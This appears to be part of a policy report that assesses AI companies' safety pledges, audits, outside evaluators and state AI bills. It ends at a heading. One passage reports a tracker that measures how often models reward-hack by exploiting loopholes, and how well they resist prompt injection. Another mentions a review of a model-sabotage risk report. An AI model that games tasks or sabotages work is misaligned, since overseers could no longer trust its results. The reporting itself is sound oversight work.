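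The same company can score 80% on one audit and get a C+ on the other because the auditors set different standards. Wang and colleagues looked for the minimum that would count as keeping a promise. The Future of Life Institute's experts judged whether companies were doing enough, including in areas where they had promised little. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns controlling AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, and none had promised the White House to solve that problem. The experts also criticised Anthropic for its military work, which none of the eight commitments rules out. A poor grade may therefore mean that a company promised too little, and does not by itself show whether it kept its promises.

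One big advantage of an overall judgement is that it can take account of promises a company has withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The experts called this "moving goalposts". An auditor who compared each company's conduct with its current policy would find nothing wrong, because the company would be keeping the weaker promise.

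The letter grades come from averages on the American college scale, rounded down, where a C+ starts at 2.3. OpenAI averaged 2.28, so it fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one by missing the cutoff by two hundredths of a point. Headlines about a company going up or down a grade may therefore reflect only a small difference in score.

### Who does the grading

Auditors can be interested parties too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, describes its index as impartial, but it also campaigns for regulation. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules, according to the institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. The index's seven experts are unpaid volunteers, most of them university researchers, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws.

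Low grades for the whole industry strengthen the case for regulation, so a careful reader should discount the general gloom a little, as they would discount a developer's optimism. The order of the companies is more credible, because a campaigner for regulation has less reason to care whether Anthropic beats Google. (It might still be kinder to companies that support regulation, as Anthropic often has.)

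Four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford conducted the White House audit, and none had an obvious stake in which company came first. Bommasani was funded by a Stanford fellowship. The paper also discloses Bommasani's work on the European Union's code of practice for AI and describes it as entirely unrelated to the audit.

### Where the rankings agree and clash

Only four companies appear in both audits. Anthropic and OpenAI swap first and second place, Google is third in both, and Meta is fourth. The similar rankings are reassuring because the audits were 18 months apart and one used strict rules while the other used expert opinion. But both relied heavily on what companies publish, so they could share a mistake.

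In another scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score how much companies disclose about their main models, rather than their conduct. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that in the 2025 edition IBM got 95 out of 100, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle, and xAI got 14. IBM had scored only 53% on the White House commitments, so a company can evidently be very open about how it built a model without having much to report about red-teaming or protecting weights. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the researchers had added new indicators and companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

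Testing models directly avoids relying on paperwork. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the institute's grades don't certify how safely any particular model works in use. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that does examine behaviour, launched by the start-up Gray Swan in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's two best-known models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. This ranking broadly matches the institute's.

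Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, but two of the company's newer models were the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. A single grade for Google averages over such differences. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings, though it is also developing safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models were among the worst performers.

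Tests like these are better evidence about safety than a search through company documents, but they are not audits of pledges either. The pledges companies made to the White House set no numerical targets for model behavior, such as cheating less than 5% of the time. Until pledges include such targets, an auditor can measure how a model behaves or check whether a company did what it said, but will struggle to do both at once.

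### Responsible Care: a pledge without sanctions

The chemical industry is a rare case where outsiders could compare companies that made a pledge with companies that didn't. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

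Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify their assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The White House commitments resemble the programme in all these respects.

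King and Lenox had mandatory reports to work from, which auditors of AI companies lack. Since 1987 the US government had required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, whether or not their owners had joined a voluntary program. The study covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies over the ten years to 1996. Of those companies, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

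They first weighted the chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that. Averaging over a company's plants showed whether it was dirtier or cleaner than its peers. Finally, they compared how quickly members and non-members improved from one year to the next, adjusting for differences such as size and how well known the company was. (They measured fame by asking business students which names they recognised.)

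Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from the association's good name. Membership was therefore, if anything, a mild warning sign.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. This difference was small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant under a stricter method that compared each company only with itself. That method relies only on data from the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox concluded that the evidence of harm was weak, but that there was no sign the programme had made its members improve faster.

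A second comparison included the years before the programme began. After 1989, the yearly improvement in non-members' emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' improvement rose by only about 2. When King and Lenox looked at individual plants instead of whole companies, they found that improvement at members' plants did speed up noticeably, but only about half as much as at non-members' plants.

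There are other ways to read these results. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme might also have led companies that stayed out to improve by drawing attention to them, in which case comparing members with those companies would hide its benefits. The data also cover only toxic chemical emissions, while Responsible Care dealt with other areas such as emergency planning and workers' safety. These objections make it hard to say that the programme failed, but they are not evidence that it worked.

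The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly 50% over the decade. An auditor who looked only at members would have seen large improvements and might have credited the pledge. Readers of the White House audit are in the same position, because it scored only signatories, and only once. Without scores for companies that didn't sign, or for the same companies before they signed, nobody can tell how much of the 52% resulted from the commitments.

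Bad results can push a programme to change. When the Duke Chronicle covered the research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had replaced its old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. In King's view, the programmes that work usually have outsiders checking compliance, and campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

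A study like this of AI pledges would need a record that covers both companies that signed a pledge and companies that did not. The incident reports that SB 53 requires could supply part of that record, but only if California published enough detail for researchers to compare companies. Researchers would also need enough non-signers to form a control group. Most of the leading American developers signed the White House commitments, and a control group consisting only of xAI would be very small.

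## The terms of AI safety pledges: conditions, enforcement and outside checks

The wording of a pledge limits how much anyone should believe it, and readers can examine that wording on the day the companies sign. An audit has to wait until the companies have had time to keep the pledge.

### Five tests

A reader can put the same questions to any pledge:

- Is the promise specific enough to break? No company can break a promise to "take safety seriously", but it can break a promise to publish a test report by 1 March.
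- What does keeping it cost? As with any costly signal, the promise is most informative if it would hurt a careless developer more than a careful one.
- May the developer change it alone?
- Can outsiders see a breach?
- Does a breach have consequences, such as a fine, a lost contract or a scandal?

A pledge that does well on one test of credibility can lose that advantage by doing badly on another. Suppose a developer promises to halt work if its models reach some level of danger. If a halt would cost $3 billion and there is a 20% chance that the models will reach that level, the promise has an expected cost of $600 million. But suppose the developer can withdraw the promise at a cost of $100 million in lost trust. If it cares only about money, it will withdraw rather than halt, and the expected cost falls to $20 million. For such a developer, the cost of withdrawing limits how much the promise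 can cost.

### The Seoul commitments

By February 2025 more companies had joined the 16 original signatories, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the same title, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how it will keep its models below them, and to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If it can't keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it must not develop or deploy the model.

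Each company sets its own threshold for intolerable risk, so the pledge is less strict than it sounds. Tech Monitor pointed out that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. Under the same wording, a company that considers a risk intolerable only if it could kill a million people has promised far less than one that sets the limit at a thousand. OpenAI's promise of September 2026 to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard has the same weakness, since OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Signatories may also change their approach if they publish their reasons, and may withhold commercially sensitive information if they judge that releasing it would do more harm than good to society.

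The deadline was the easiest term to check. Anyone could see that xAI met it in February 2025 with a document marked as a draft. The other terms are harder to check. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by making its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available before publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The wording doesn't settle the dispute, because the commitments call for public transparency without setting a deadline for each model. They also don't name anyone to judge the dispute.

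A promise to a particular recipient is easier to monitor because the recipient can tell whether it has been kept. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. The following April, Politico found that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

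### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before most developers had a safety framework, and has revised it several times. The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, borrowing the idea from rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not provide the safeguards its models required.

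| Version | Added or strengthened | Weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Published summaries of its findings on capabilities and safeguards | Longest gap between rounds of testing rose from three months to six; lower safeguards became possible if a competitor was already creating the same danger |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A further threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | |
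| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security standard for the next level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases; a public list of safety goals | The promise to pause regardless of what competitors did |

Some of these changes look routine. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to avoid rushed tests, which is reasonable because a rushed test can miss some of a model's capabilities. Version 2.2 is harder to defend because it narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The narrower standard may have been sensible all along, but Anthropic can't expect much credit for meeting a standard it had changed so recently.

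Anthropic's promise to pause weakened in stages. In 2023 the main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose recklessness threatened imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic said it would invoke this only in consultation with governments. By October 2024 it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The 2026 version separated Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and moved much of the stricter material into the recommendations. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company would still consider a delay if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

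Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, because tests could neither show that a model was dangerous nor rule it out. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the security it had expected to need at higher levels was more than one company could build without government help.

On the five tests, the 2026 version is much less demanding than the original, but a breach is easier to see. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) says he had been sceptical of the periodic reports but changed his mind after finding that Anthropic was disclosing alarming things it was not obliged to. His approval depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst.

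### The six-company accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. The long extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) set out four layers of control:

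- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The promise to use an outside auditor is more specific than a general promise to be careful, because a company without one would plainly be in breach. But the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer sets up a weak test for dangerous biological knowledge and runs it every week as planned, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works. Financial auditors avoid this problem because they check a company's accounts against rules the company didn't write. In place of such rules, the accord's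 signatories have agreed only to meet and develop standards.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it. An outsider could therefore learn that an audit took place but not what it found. The accord also states no penalty. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quoted the phrase "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought the accord should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended.

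Five of the six companies had already promised in Seoul not to build or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep within their own thresholds. The four layers contain no such promise. The accord adds an auditor and a board committee, so its checks are stronger than those in the Seoul promise, but it requires less of a company when a check goes badly.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The first signatories were ten companies, four civil-society groups and the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.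 Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed the Seoul commitments, the White House accord and the Paris Call.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers of advanced models promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, set up ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats in a shared public repository.

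The repository is the most useful idea in the Call. Companies now report their tests in whatever form they choose, and a standard format would let outsiders compare models and see what a developer had left out. Much would depend on who decides which results are sensitive. The French presidency's communiqué announcing the Call gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so the repository has no deadline.

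Signing also requires a much bigger sacrifice from some companies than from others. Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters, can promise a way to switch off its models without giving up much. Installing such a switch need not be very expensive for OpenAI, but using it would be, because customers run their businesses on its systems.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*) that he did not object to anything in the declaration, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

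### How the texts compare

The table gives the first version of Anthropic's policy as well as version 3.0, because they score so differently.

| Text | Specific enough to break? | Cost of keeping it | Can the developer change it alone? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Consequences in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | The deadline was; the thresholds are each company's own | Low, unless a model crosses a threshold | It can change its own framework, with published reasons | A missing framework, yes; a crossed threshold, rarely | None |
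| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Mostly | Possibly a halt to development | Yes, with its board's approval | Partly | None |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | The reports are; many safety goals are not firm promises | Moderate | Yes, with its board's approval | More easily than before | None |
| Six-company accord, 2026 | Having an auditor is; "robust" controls are not | Low to moderate | Not the joint text, but it designs its own controls | Mostly not | None |
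| Paris Call, 2026 | Barely | Low for most signatories | Not the joint text, but nothing binds it to stay | Only if the repository appears | None |

None of the texts passes all five tests, and the last column is the same for all of them. A company that breaks a promise can still be publicly embarrassed, but only if somebody notices, so this pressure is weakest on the companies that disclose the least. Anthropic's commitment to regular Risk Reports is probably the easiest of these promises to hold a company to. The original promise to pause would have been the strongest evidence of sincerity if it had been harder to withdraw.

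### Should a developer be able to revise its promises?

Critics argue that a pledge binds nobody if the company can withdraw it under competitive pressure, because that is when the pledge is needed. A pledge to pause is easy to keep when there is little such pressure. If the developer drops it once pausing would mean losing customers, people were wrong to rely on it, and they may have included legislators deciding whether a law was necessary. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised a different concern about Anthropic's 2026 revision when he spoke to *TIME*. He warned that without a fixed line, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

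One of the developers' two arguments is that fixed promises become outdated. Nobody in 2023 knew how to measure whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and a company that stuck to its first guess could spend its effort on the wrong tests. This is a good argument for changing methods, but it does little to justify less protection, since Anthropic could have replaced a bad test with a better one and still promised to stop if the model failed.

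The other part of the argument is that no developer can keep a promise alone if doing so puts it at a competitive disadvantage. If one careful company pauses and three careless ones don't, the careless ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the world may be no safer. OpenAI allowed for this in April 2025, when it revised its framework to permit weaker requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument is strongest for a company whose absence would make little difference to what its competitors do. It is also convenient, because any company with several competitors can truthfully cite them as a reason to weaken its own commitments.

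A conditional promise would answer much of this objection. A developer could commit to pausing if named competitors did the same, so it would risk much less by keeping its word. If they agreed, it would also lose its excuse for withdrawing. A second option is for a company to promise that any weakening of its commitments would take effect only after six months' notice, and never for a model already in training. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have announced its narrower security standard in May 2025, but the change would not have applied to the model it released the following week.

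### Evaluators inside the company

Outside checks can help with the fourth test, whether anyone can see a breach, but for years evaluators had too little access to carry them out. METR's staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 but concluded that they could not judge it reliably without testing the final version and being able to train it further themselves. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the group's early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others as informal, and calls for formal arrangements that guarantee access.

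Anthropic announced such an arrangement in October 2026. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR staff have access like that of employees, and METR will publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that six people have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ as follows.

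| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much as in the second tier |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

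Reviewers' right to publish matters most to an undecided reader, who cannot inspect either company. SecureBio's right is weak, because a company that can refuse publication can release favorable reviews and withhold the others. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights later. METR has a far stronger position, since Anthropic cannot veto its findings and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers published, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

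Redaction still limits outside review, because a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. The amount of computing power behind a model, for example, is commercially valuable but also helps an evaluator judge how fast the company's models are improving. METR has addressed this problem in its review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by a model. It saw the full text and judged the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). This gives readers an outside opinion on whether the redactions were justified, which is much more credible than the company's own.

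Delaying a report can do as much damage as redacting it. If developers replace models every few months, a report published three months late may describe a model that few people still use. OpenAI can request a delay but not require one, though an assessor that wants to keep its access will find some requests hard to refuse.

### Who chooses, who pays and who can end it

Payment is the most familiar threat to independence. METR has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted computing credits. It has other funding, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay its assessors, some of whom decline, and payment does not depend on the result. This rules out paying for a favorable result, but it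 doesn't remove an assessor's hope of another contract.

Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, fits this standard poorly because it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. In December 2025 the two companies formed a business group to bring Claude to large corporate customers. OpenAI chose Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. Any resulting bias would presumably be against OpenAI.

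Both developers choose their evaluators, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this may matter. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories later polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the factory's choice of auditor. METR also has little in common with a financially struggling local auditor.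 Still, neither AI developer has adopted random assignment or central payment, although both measures would be possible.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. The point about authority is stronger. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

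METR's record so far offers some reassurance. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating research, and found that the report's evidence did not by itself support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests. A reviewer eager to please would probably have left out the criticism. Still, METR's agreement with the conclusion did Anthropic no harm. It will be more informative to see what happens when METR finds something that should delay a profitable model, including whether METR keeps its access to the company.

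Based on the available terms, METR's arrangement at Anthropic does much to address the concern that a company will hide bad results, and OpenAI's agreements do somewhat less. Neither does much about the concern that the company chooses its own evaluator and can end the evaluation.

### How a law can enforce a promise

None of the four pledges carries a penalty, but a company that breaks one could still face a penalty under the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about something important to their choices, and a published promise can be deceptive if the company doesn't keep it. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted an order governing its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. This route is slow, and it works best for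 firm statements of fact, because a vague promise, such as one of "robust" controls, is hard to prove false.

Investors can also sue over misleading safety statements. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, shareholders argued that the company had misled them about its commitment to safety, and the case settled for $265 million. Anthropic and OpenAI will be more exposed to such claims once they sell shares to the public. That may make their safety statements more accurate, but it may also make them vaguer, since courts tend to dismiss claims based on statements of general optimism.

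California's SB 53 is more direct because it penalises large developers that break their published frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may revise its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so the law doesn't automatically make promises that appear only in that policy enforceable.

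A law of this kind gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be fined only for breaking what they chose to write down. A legislature can counter this by requiring minimum contents, as SB 53 does to a limited extent by listing the subjects a framework must cover. The European Union goes further, because the AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they sign its voluntary code of practice. The European Commission can fine providers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Signing the code helps a developer show that it complies, and one that doesn't sign must show this another way.

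The White House accord allows for a similar step. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as technology evolves. The drafters of such a law would have to decide what makes a control robust, who qualifies as an independent auditor, and who can read the auditor's report.

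## Case reports: AI developers' support for bills and advocacy groups

Supporting a bill tests a developer differently from making a pledge, because a legislature can impose terms that the company would not have written for itself. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed several AI bills, and Anthropic also drafted a bill itself. Both companies and OpenAI's president also gave money to groups that campaigned on AI laws.

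Most of what is known about these episodes comes from journalists, who tend to write about an endorsement when somebody objects to it, so the five cases below probably show more suspicion than an ordinary endorsement attracts. Most of the objectors were legislators, law professors, lobbyists and campaigners with settled views, so their reactions are weak evidence of what an undecided voter would think. A bill's later success or failure also can't show what effect the endorsement had, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

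### SB 1047 and SB 53: Anthropic in California

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans, undergo audits and share responsibility for catastrophes that their models helped to cause. Anthropic first told legislators that it would support the bill if it were amended. They accepted many of its amendments but left out many others. On 21 August 2024, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Anthropic (2024) also described its remaining concerns to the governor, including the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

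The bill could have been expensive for Anthropic. The company thought it could manage the compliance work, but the law would have tied its liability for a disaster to the quality of its safety plan. The amendments had already reduced the potential cost by dropping a proposed regulator and narrowing the state's power to act before a disaster. Even so, Google and Meta raised objections, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Anthropic was breaking with its main rivals, so it was not simply defending a common industry position. Its hedging also counts in its favour, since a company that wanted only to look responsible had little reason to list the bill's faults. (The list did double as a request for gentle enforcement.)

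Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A California State Assembly analysis quotes him agreeing that developers must adopt safety protocols, but refusing to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with much less hesitation. *SB 53 might actually pass*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, called the bill a "watered-down successor" and described liability for catastrophic harm as the most controversial provision of SB 1047. SB 53 has no such provision. In its 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It had called harder incentives, such as liability, essential. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its published framework but not for writing a weak one, so it lacks much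 of what Anthropic had said a good law needed.

This means Anthropic gave up less by endorsing the bill, particularly as it said the law would formalise what it already did. It doesn't make the endorsement insincere, because a company can reasonably back the strongest bill likely to pass, and Amodei told KQED that SB 53 could go further. OpenAI (2025) sought even easier requirements in a letter to California that August, asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

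The best-known attack on Anthropic's motives came in October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had published an essay comparing AI to a "real and mysterious creature", 404 Media reported. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded on X. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups.

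Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei followed with a statement, quoted by Market Briefs, about being honest about both risks and benefits and working with anyone serious about getting AI right. Amodei also argued that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. The month before, discussing SB 53's exemption for smaller companies, Amodei had told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

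The exemption is a good answer to the charge against SB 53, but a weaker one to the broader complaint about a "frenzy" of state laws, since a growing company might have to follow different rules in several states. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists invest in start-ups, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's view of SB 53 because of its business should discount his for the same reason.

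Legislators who wanted the bill welcomed Anthropic's endorsement. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, praised the company as a "courageous and steadfast champion". The trade groups CTA and Chamber of Progress were lobbying against SB 53 at the time, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* called the endorsement a rare and major win. But the state Senate had already passed the bill, and its text drew on a report that Governor Newsom had commissioned, which may well have mattered more to him than Anthropic's opinion.

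### SB 3444: OpenAI and liability in Illinois

In April 2026 OpenAI was supporting SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over the most serious harms. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a "critical harm" as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system acting largely on its own in a way that would be criminal for a person. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, had followed the protocol before release, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

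The liability protection would have applied only to the most severe harms. For example, if a developer had carelessly, but not recklessly, released a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, the victims could have sued the developer for negligence if 99 people were seriously injured, but not if 100 were.

OpenAI would have given up very little in return. It already published the kind of documents the bill called for. The bill listed the subjects that a protocol had to summarise but set no minimum level of safety, and it let developers redact trade secrets. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's requirements or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency, both of which OpenAI had asked California to recognise eight months earlier.

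Anthropic opposed the bill, as Wired first reported. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Two law professors also criticised it. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that proving intent would be very hard where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible". Weil already had a position on the issue, having worked with legislators elsewhere on bills to increase developers' liability, but anyone can check the argument against the bill's text.

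SB 3444 would have shielded Anthropic as well as OpenAI, so Anthropic went against its own interest by opposing it. Anthropic also supported SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That bill could have hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic. According to EPIC, at least seven families had already sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. Anthropic therefore deserves more credit for opposing SB 3444 than for supporting SB 3261.

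OpenAI said that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. There is a case for limiting liability, since fear of ruinous lawsuits can keep useful products off the market, and protection could reward companies for taking precautions. But SB 3444 was poorly designed for this purpose, because a company could have qualified for protection by describing weak precautions and following them.

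The bill never left committee, and the record in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) ends on 22 May, when the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills. Experts had already told Munis that it was unlikely to pass, so its failure can't be credited to Anthropic. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI employees had also expressed disappointment with the company's support for the bill; in the following weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315.

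SB 315 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report dangerous incidents and undergo annual independent audits. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, that the House passed it unanimously, and that only five senators voted against it. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. The governor signed the bill on 6 July, and it takes effect in 2028.

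Within a few months, OpenAI had backed one Illinois bill that limited developers' liability and another that required annual audits. Both had "safety" in their titles, so someone who knew only that OpenAI supported an AI safety bill in Illinois could not have told which one.

### The FRONTIER Act and Leading the Future

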